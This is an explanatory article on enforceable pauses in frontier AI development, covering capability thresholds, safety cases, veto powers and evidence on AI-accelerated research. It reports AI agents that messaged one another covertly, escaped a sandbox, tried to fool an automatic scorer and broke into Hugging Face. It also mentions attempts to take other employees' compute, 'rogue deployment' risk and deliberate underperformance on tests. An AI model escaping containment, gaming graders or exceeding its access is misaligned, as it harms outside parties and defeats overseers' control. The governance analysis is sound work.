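# Enforceable pauses in AI development: separating the discovery of new capabilities from permission to use them

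## What capability discovery and deployment permission are

An enforceable pause in AI development lets someone other than the developer stop work on an AI model, or stop its use, until the developer meets a stated condition. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The company that discovers what a new model can do usually also decides whether to train it further, give it to staff, use it to build the next model, or sell it. Proposals for enforceable pauses try to separate these two roles.

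### One model from training to release

A model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers call the computing power this uses "compute" and measure it in chip-hours or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. For example, if 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 240 million chip-hours. Laws often define a frontier model by its training FLOP because a developer can calculate that number before the model exists, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Management alone decides whether to start a pretraining run. During the run, the developer mostly learns how well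 the model predicts text, and nobody uses the model for work.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of checks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Many of the tasks involve acting on a computer, so developers run them in sandboxes, which are virtual machines meant to isolate the model from everything else. This stage shows the developer what the model can do over long stretches of work, and also creates much of that ability. The developer again decides internally whether to continue. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers, all OpenAI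 employees, would review the documentation and that each could veto the run; it listed the research head, the safety head and the chief scientist.

Testing overlaps with training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies that set out when to test a model (during training, before deployment and after it) and under what conditions the company would halt development. Tests can greatly change a developer's understanding of a model. OpenAI first suspected that its model Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, ran more evaluations, and confirmed it on September 1, 2026 in *Path to Astra*. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company decides internally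 how to respond to such a finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Companies often use a model internally long before any customer sees it, and they generally don't need anyone outside the company to agree. Staff have the model write code, run experiments, and produce training data or grades for other models. The use that matters most to the debate is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, code and run the experiments that improve AI. If the improved models then help build better ones, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. IFP, a policy institute in Washington, divides the required ability into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. The evidence is stronger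 for engineering, where the length of task that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. In August 2026 it was less clear whether partial automation was already speeding up progress, because Anthropic's own benchmarks pointed to a faster trend and those of the research group Epoch AI did not.

The developer then releases the model, often first to selected customers or in a version with fewer abilities, and later to the general public. It now learns how the model behaves when millions of people use it. Governments have begun to take part in decisions about release. In 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that officials judged GPT-5.6 to be similarly capable and made OpenAI postpone its full release and offer it in tiers with limited access. Both interventions came after the companies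 had trained and tested the models.

### The two definitions, and four kinds of delay

Capability discovery is training or testing that shows what a new model can do. A finding is a measure of how often a particular model completes a kind of task with given tools, a given amount of computing effort, and given safeguards on or off. Deployment permission is approval to use a model, inside the company or for customers, on terms that specify which users, what work and what safeguards. A permission decision is a yes or no that someone must give before a named development step may start or continue. A finding does not settle what permission to give. For example, OpenAI's findings about Astra are compatible with locking the model away, lending it to security teams, or selling it behind strong safeguards.

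Running a model looks much the same in a test and at work. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would lose anything useful by discarding everything from the run except the measurements. It would lose nothing after a pure test, but if staff would miss code or training data that the model produced, they were using the model.

People also say "pause" for several different measures.

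| Measure | What stops | What may go on | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A named step, such as a training run | All other steps | On a date, or when the developer meets a condition |
| Slowdown, or pacing | Nothing outright | Every step, at a lower rate | Whoever set the rate changes it |
| Ban | The named step, with no expected end | Work outside its terms | Someone makes the case for lifting it |
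| Release delay | Access for customers | Training, testing and staff use | On a date, or when the developer meets a condition |

OpenAI's suspension of some reinforcement learning in August 2026 was a pause, while the hold on GPT-5.6 was a release delay. The two affect the pace of AI very differently. During a release delay, the developer can still use the model to build its successor, so AI capabilities keep advancing while the public waits for access.

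### Where the line is hard to draw

A finished model that only staff use is in deployment under the definition above, although it has not been released in the everyday sense and a rule about release would not cover it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff use can also go wrong in its own way. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that took misaligned actions, meaning ones its users had not wanted, during internal deployment. OpenAI replayed some of those sessions under a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the actions. OpenAI judged all the actions the system missed to be low in severity, including a failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources.

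A developer learns what a model is like by having its staff use it, so a company that needs permission for staff use seems likely to know less about its models. This is a reason to grant narrow permissions (a few users, a few tasks, close monitoring) more than a reason to drop the requirement. Automated AI research would need a wider permission.

A different problem arises when publishing a finding is itself dangerous. Suppose a model under test discovers a flaw in widely used software. Restricting the model does not help once people learn of the flaw, because they can exploit it without the model. Someone therefore has to decide who may know about the flaw, separately from deciding whether to permit deployment. So far, developers have made the decision about disclosure themselves, together with the affected parties or the government. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about flaws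 its models had found, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for finding weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Such secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the findings.

The remaining case is a model that acts on outside systems while its developer is still testing it. This is discovery in purpose, but the owner of the outside system cannot distinguish it from use or from an attack.

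### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), the company never intended to release. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left out other safeguards. It intended each running copy of a model, called an agent, to work alone and without internet access.

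The agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI stressed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told them to target it. Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part, as agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

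Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact, that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were hunting for the test's solutions, but the investigators thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The inquiry was narrow, centring on July 7 to 13 and leaving out the earlier episodes in training and OpenAI's own handling of events. It also relied heavily on AI to read over a thousand very long transcripts.

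The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI's technical report added that agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and found no effect on OpenAI's customer data. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and contacted law enforcement before it knew whose model was involved. OpenAI told it on July 20, a week after the break-in.

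The prototype's status matters more to the distinction between discovery and permission than the size of the damage. OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so a rule that controls only release would never have covered it. OpenAI's framework did require safeguards during development, but only for models at its Critical level, and OpenAI placed no model at that level until Astra in September.

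OpenAI did decide whether to continue, and quite junior people may have made the decision. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were exchanging messages through shared infrastructure. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. In late May, an internal team had already seen messages between agents and forbidden internet access. OpenAI later found that severe cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

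One reason to require permission for some tests, as well as for deployment, is that a developer that does not yet know how capable a model is cannot be sure what will contain it. OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, and the agents still got out through flaws nobody knew about. There is also some support for the view that this was a containment failure, which calls for better sandboxes rather than limits on discovery. OpenAI found afterwards that its production setup could cut the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team over a day before the breach. Measuring a model's full cyber ability may require switching off refusals, but developers can keep the monitoring on while they do it.

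Anthropic and Meta also disclosed milder cases of autonomous hacking by their models. In those cases, the models already had internet access, by design or by mistake, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

### How the subject reached politics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. The proposed pause would have limited the discovery of new capabilities by stopping training, but companies could have kept selling their existing models.

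In a later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,224 in the copy in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By early August the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argued that any company or country that slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage. They asked for the means to slow down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*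 pointed out, did not ask for a stop or a pause. IFP found the request worth acting on but "pacing" too vague to legislate. It suggested setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, with a developer that crosses one moving resources to safety work or to wider use of existing models.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because of AI's growing part in building the next AI and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the question had always been "what would you do with the extra time?", and the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment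 from them. Now, he argued, there was plenty to study. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. It does not halt training. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders took a related position in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

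## The argument for taking the decision away from the developer

The case for giving someone other than the developer the power to say no rests on five premises:

1. Developers often learn of a model's dangerous capabilities only after training it.
2. Automated AI research may shorten the time between one jump in capability and the next.
3. A developer with competitors has reason to read unclear results favourably.
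4. An outside body with enough time, access and power would decide better.
5. The harm that its decisions avoid is greater than the cost of delay.

If the first three claims are true, developers will sometimes decide badly and will have less time to notice their mistakes. It doesn't follow that anyone else would decide better, or that better decisions would be worth the wait. There is much less evidence on those two points.

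### What a developer knows before training ends

OpenAI had already trained Astra when testing showed that the model could attack well-protected systems. METR similarly examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents already working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Even tests of a finished model may not establish what it can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

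Developers can, however, estimate a model's abilities before training ends by extrapolating from earlier models and testing partly trained versions. The internal data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's scores. Such forecasts probably work better for average performance than for a particular skill, such as chaining several security flaws into one attack. The claim that developers can discover a model's abilities only after training is therefore too strong for general ability, but about right for some of the abilities that worry people most.

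If a developer can't tell before training what a model will be able to do, a regulator can't either. That uncertainty is a good reason to require permission between training and use. Requiring permission before training needs another justification, such as the risk that a model does harm during training or testing, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's own research its model Claude does, and also covers the oversight of agents and the division of compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into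 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 4 the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of it fully autonomously.

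The obvious weakness of the 26 per cent figure is that it comes from Claude rating itself. It also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the research goes. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. If the 26 per cent stood for working time, and Claude did that part instantly but helped with nothing else, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast.

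There is some evidence on research taste as well as engineering. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. IFP notes that in a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent.

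The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks studying whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give these estimates:

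| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth in the index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in the index, under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth in the index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

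METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It said the lower figure of 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

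Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026) estimated the size of that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimated that they would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about AI's part. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones,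 which raised Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold increase. That agreement is suggestive at most, because people are bad at judging their own speed-up and Cotra's figure depends on a very simple model.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Yet on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google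 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements may be true, because "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI helping with debugging to AI running the whole process, and the remark came at least a month after the report. The incentives also differed. Reporting rapid acceleration in a safety report could lead to tighter controls, while reporting it in an interview about a run of product launches is good publicity.

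Epoch AI is an outsider, so it has less reason to favour either answer. Its benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August, and its researcher Owen (2026) answered *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with an early "no". This conflicts with METR less than it seems to, because AI could speed up research without being able to automate it fully, and the benchmark trend may lack the models that matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that its internal models rule this out.

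AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic substantially, though it is unclear how far this is true elsewhere. That is enough to support the premise, which is only that this may happen. If the time between jumps fell from eight months to four, a three-month outside review would take up three-quarters of the gap instead of three-eighths.

### How a competing developer reads unclear results

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought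 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic then wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

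An earlier case supports the same argument. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and thought the report overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests.

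These leanings are small and all come from one company. They are known because Anthropic gave METR private material, which suggests that it was not set on hiding things. Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices attract recruits and customers, and rivals copy them to avoid losing out. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the standard at the top of this race is still woefully inadequate.

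The premise requires only that a developer resolve close calls in its own favour somewhat more often than a neutral judge would, which even an honest developer could do. The two Anthropic reports are consistent with this, but they can't show how common it is, and companies that allow no outside review may well be worse.

### Whether outsiders would decide better

In both reviews, METR found faults in Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. If METR had held a veto, it would presumably have let the company go ahead. The reviews show that outsiders can correct a developer's account of its risks, but not yet that they would make better decisions. There is no public case of an outside body blocking a model and later evidence proving it right.

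Outsiders can also be badly wrong about what is coming. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was more wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's assessment to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. But both groups changed their minds once METR had seen data from inside the company, which suggests that poor access was a large part of the problem.

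No existing body has all the time, access and power that the premise assumes. METR had eleven weeks and unusual though limited access, but no power to stop anything. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other outsiders can't check METR's judgement. The US government has power, but IFP argues that it lacks the institutions to follow technical developments or coordinate a response. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and would place CAISI staff inside frontier companies. A poorly staffed body with a veto could easily make worse decisions than the developer.

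### Weighing the harm against the delay

A simple inequality expresses the last premise. Suppose a delay of *t* months lowers the chance of a disaster by *p*, the disaster would do harm *H*, and each month of delay forgoes benefits worth *b*. The delay is worthwhile if *p × H* exceeds *b × t*. Nobody can measure *p* or *H* with any confidence, so people who agree about the facts can still disagree about a pause.

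IFP's report treats the danger as serious but uncertain. It says that automated research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and could reduce human oversight. It also considers whether the gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public could give the company great economic or political power. But IFP finds these risks hard to evaluate on present evidence. Even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, and shortages of data could slow it. Gains on problems with checkable answers might also not carry over to ordinary, messy work.

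Under IFP's threshold rule, incentives to move people and compute elsewhere would apply only after a company crossed the threshold. If the probability that anyone crosses it is *q*, the expected loss from delay falls from *b × t* to *q × b × t*, plus the cost of preparing. Someone who thinks *q* is tiny expects to lose little, and can support the same rule as someone who thinks it is large. The threshold has to be set well, because it would cause needless delays if it were too low and give no protection if it were too high.

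IFP proposes that any policy adopted in the near term should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

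A veto over a developer's next step could satisfy the first two if its terms were narrow, but the last is more difficult to satisfy. None of IFP's 23 recommendations creates such a veto. IFP does warn that doing nothing is also risky, because a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

Others think it is nearly too late for conditional rules. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive during 2027, and call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If they are right, *p × H* is enormous and the inequality almost certainly holds. But their forecasts rely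 heavily on METR's assessment and share its uncertainty.

The most developed opposing argument is that powerful AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary regulation to keep up. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations, laws and working habits change slowly, so AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and banks but less so for AI companies, which adopt their own models at once. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that faster research inside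 a company does little harm until its products reach the world. That is true of many risks, but escaped agents can do harm before any product is released.

Delay also harms people who are waiting for cures. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. A regulator would get the blame for a disaster it had permitted but little blame for a cure it had delayed, so it would tend to delay too much. IFP replies that holding back the riskiest internal research frees staff and compute for spreading existing models and building scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. This reply works for a rule that limits automated research but not release, though it doesn't help patients whose cure depends on the better model.

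Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, and likens studying the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. An extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, and researchers can study this behaviour. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A pause now could also teach little about the next generation of models if they fail in new ways that nobody can study yet. That favours a short delay after each large jump in capability over one long delay.

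### Capture and abuse of the veto

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its advantage. The charge has force, because large companies can afford evaluators and long safety documents, and new competitors may not be able to. The regulator would also depend on the leading companies for technical knowledge and probably for staff. A slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts, and the head of a leading company is among those asking for one.

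Part of the reply is that a rule covering only frontier models would exempt small companies. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which a company seeking protection would not normally request. But public positions are easy to take, and the text of a bill matters more. A better safeguard is to keep the companies from choosing the threshold or the people who apply it.

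Fear of state abuse is an argument against giving this decision to a government, since one that can stop a model for safety reasons can also stop it for other reasons. It could punish a company that has criticised it, demand help with surveillance as a condition of approval, or keep the strongest models for its own agencies while everyone else waits. Because the evidence about dangerous capabilities is often secret, outsiders would struggle to tell a real safety decision from a pretext.

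Denying governments a veto would not prevent them from misusing power over AI developers, because they already have cruder tools. In 2026, the United States used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, without any law written for the purpose. Leaving every decision with the developer also concentrates power in a company that voters cannot remove. A statute creating a veto could limit the grounds for a refusal, require written reasons and a deadline, and let the developer appeal to a court. However, a court can check a refusal only if it sees the evidence and can act before the delay causes harm, and a government determined to misuse the veto would try to prevent both.

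## What a permission decision can rest on: thresholds, safety cases and risk limits

Whoever can refuse permission needs a basis for doing so. Most proposals use one of four: how much compute was used in training, what the model can do in tests, a written argument that a particular use is safe (a safety case), or an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The ones that are easier to check tend to be less closely related to danger.

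| Ground | What people measure | When they know it | Who can game it | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | Before training | The developer, by moving work outside the counted run | Misses small but capable models, catches large harmless ones |
| Measured capability | Scores on dangerous tasks | Partly during training, mostly after it | The developer, by testing weakly; the model, by underperforming | Too low |
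| Safety case | The strength of an argument about one use | Before that use, once someone has written the case | The developer, who writes it and picks the evidence | Omits the failure nobody thought of |
| Probability of catastrophe | Assessors' judgement of a coming period | Before that period begins | The developer, the assessors and the government | Could be far too high or too low |

A fixed compute limit loosens over time as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient, a developer can produce an equally capable model with a third of the FLOP, so a model that used to be over the limit can now fall under it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such gains are a very large part of the current speed-up in AI research.

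Capability tests are closer to what people worry about, but they tend to underestimate what a model can do. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a comment on the company's first safety framework, Mowshowitz argued that no test team can draw as much capability out of a model as internet users will after release, so a threshold should sit some way below the level that would do harm. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might deliberately make their models underperform, although it thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

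Honest misjudgement of a model's capabilities can be as bad as dishonesty. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what that model could do. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra compute, so developers may be tempted to reserve it for models that look dangerous. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

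### Company thresholds, and whether crossing one means stopping

The companies' own safety frameworks rest on measured capability. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. A company usually names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model has it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired each "Capability Threshold" with "Required Safeguards". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A higher one was the ability to substantially advance a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needed safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical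 also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI meant to deploy it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

Crossing any of these thresholds obliges the company to add protection, and it must halt only if that protection isn't ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The company decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so in practice it also decides whether it must halt.

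OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026, before it had confirmed that the model had reached the framework's highest level, Critical, for cyber capability. By November 18 it was listing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This is compatible with the framework, under which a Critical rating is a reason for stronger safeguards but does not bar release.

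Companies can also change the thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had one threshold for deployment and another for further training. It called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled (*OpenAI preparedness framework*, forum post). In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In August 2026 it announced another rewrite, saying the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, no longer commits the company to stop on its own if its safeguards fall behind. There are decent reasons to revise rules in a field that changes this quickly, but it means that a company approaching a threshold can always move it.

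The law now limits this freedom a little, though companies still write the commitments they are held to. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice calls for at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies the company's approach to these duties. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployments only in some cases, and only for risks from a model getting around oversight.

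### Safety cases

A threshold rule lets work continue until a test shows danger, while a safety case reverses the burden of proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

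The main claim in a safety case for testing a model's hacking ability might be that the agents in the test cannot harm outside systems. Three further claims could support it: the sandbox has no route to the internet, monitors would notice an escape within 30 minutes, and staff would then shut the test down. Each needs evidence, such as a record of attempts to break out of the sandbox. An escape does harm only when all three fail if the claims are independent barriers, but if the argument depends on every claim being true, three claims that are each 90 per cent certain make the whole only about 73 per cent certain. A reviewer therefore has to check how the claims fit together as well as whether each is true.

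A safety case is unreliable if its list of possible failures is incomplete. Someone writing one in good faith before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would have concluded that the sandbox was secure.

In its September 2026 guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026):

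1. The training team documents three things: how it trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. The work includes finding and repairing faulty tasks that a model could cheat on, repeated attempts to break the sandbox, and tamper-proof records of what agents do.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
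3. Senior reviewers read the case, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run.
5. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI publishes the findings.

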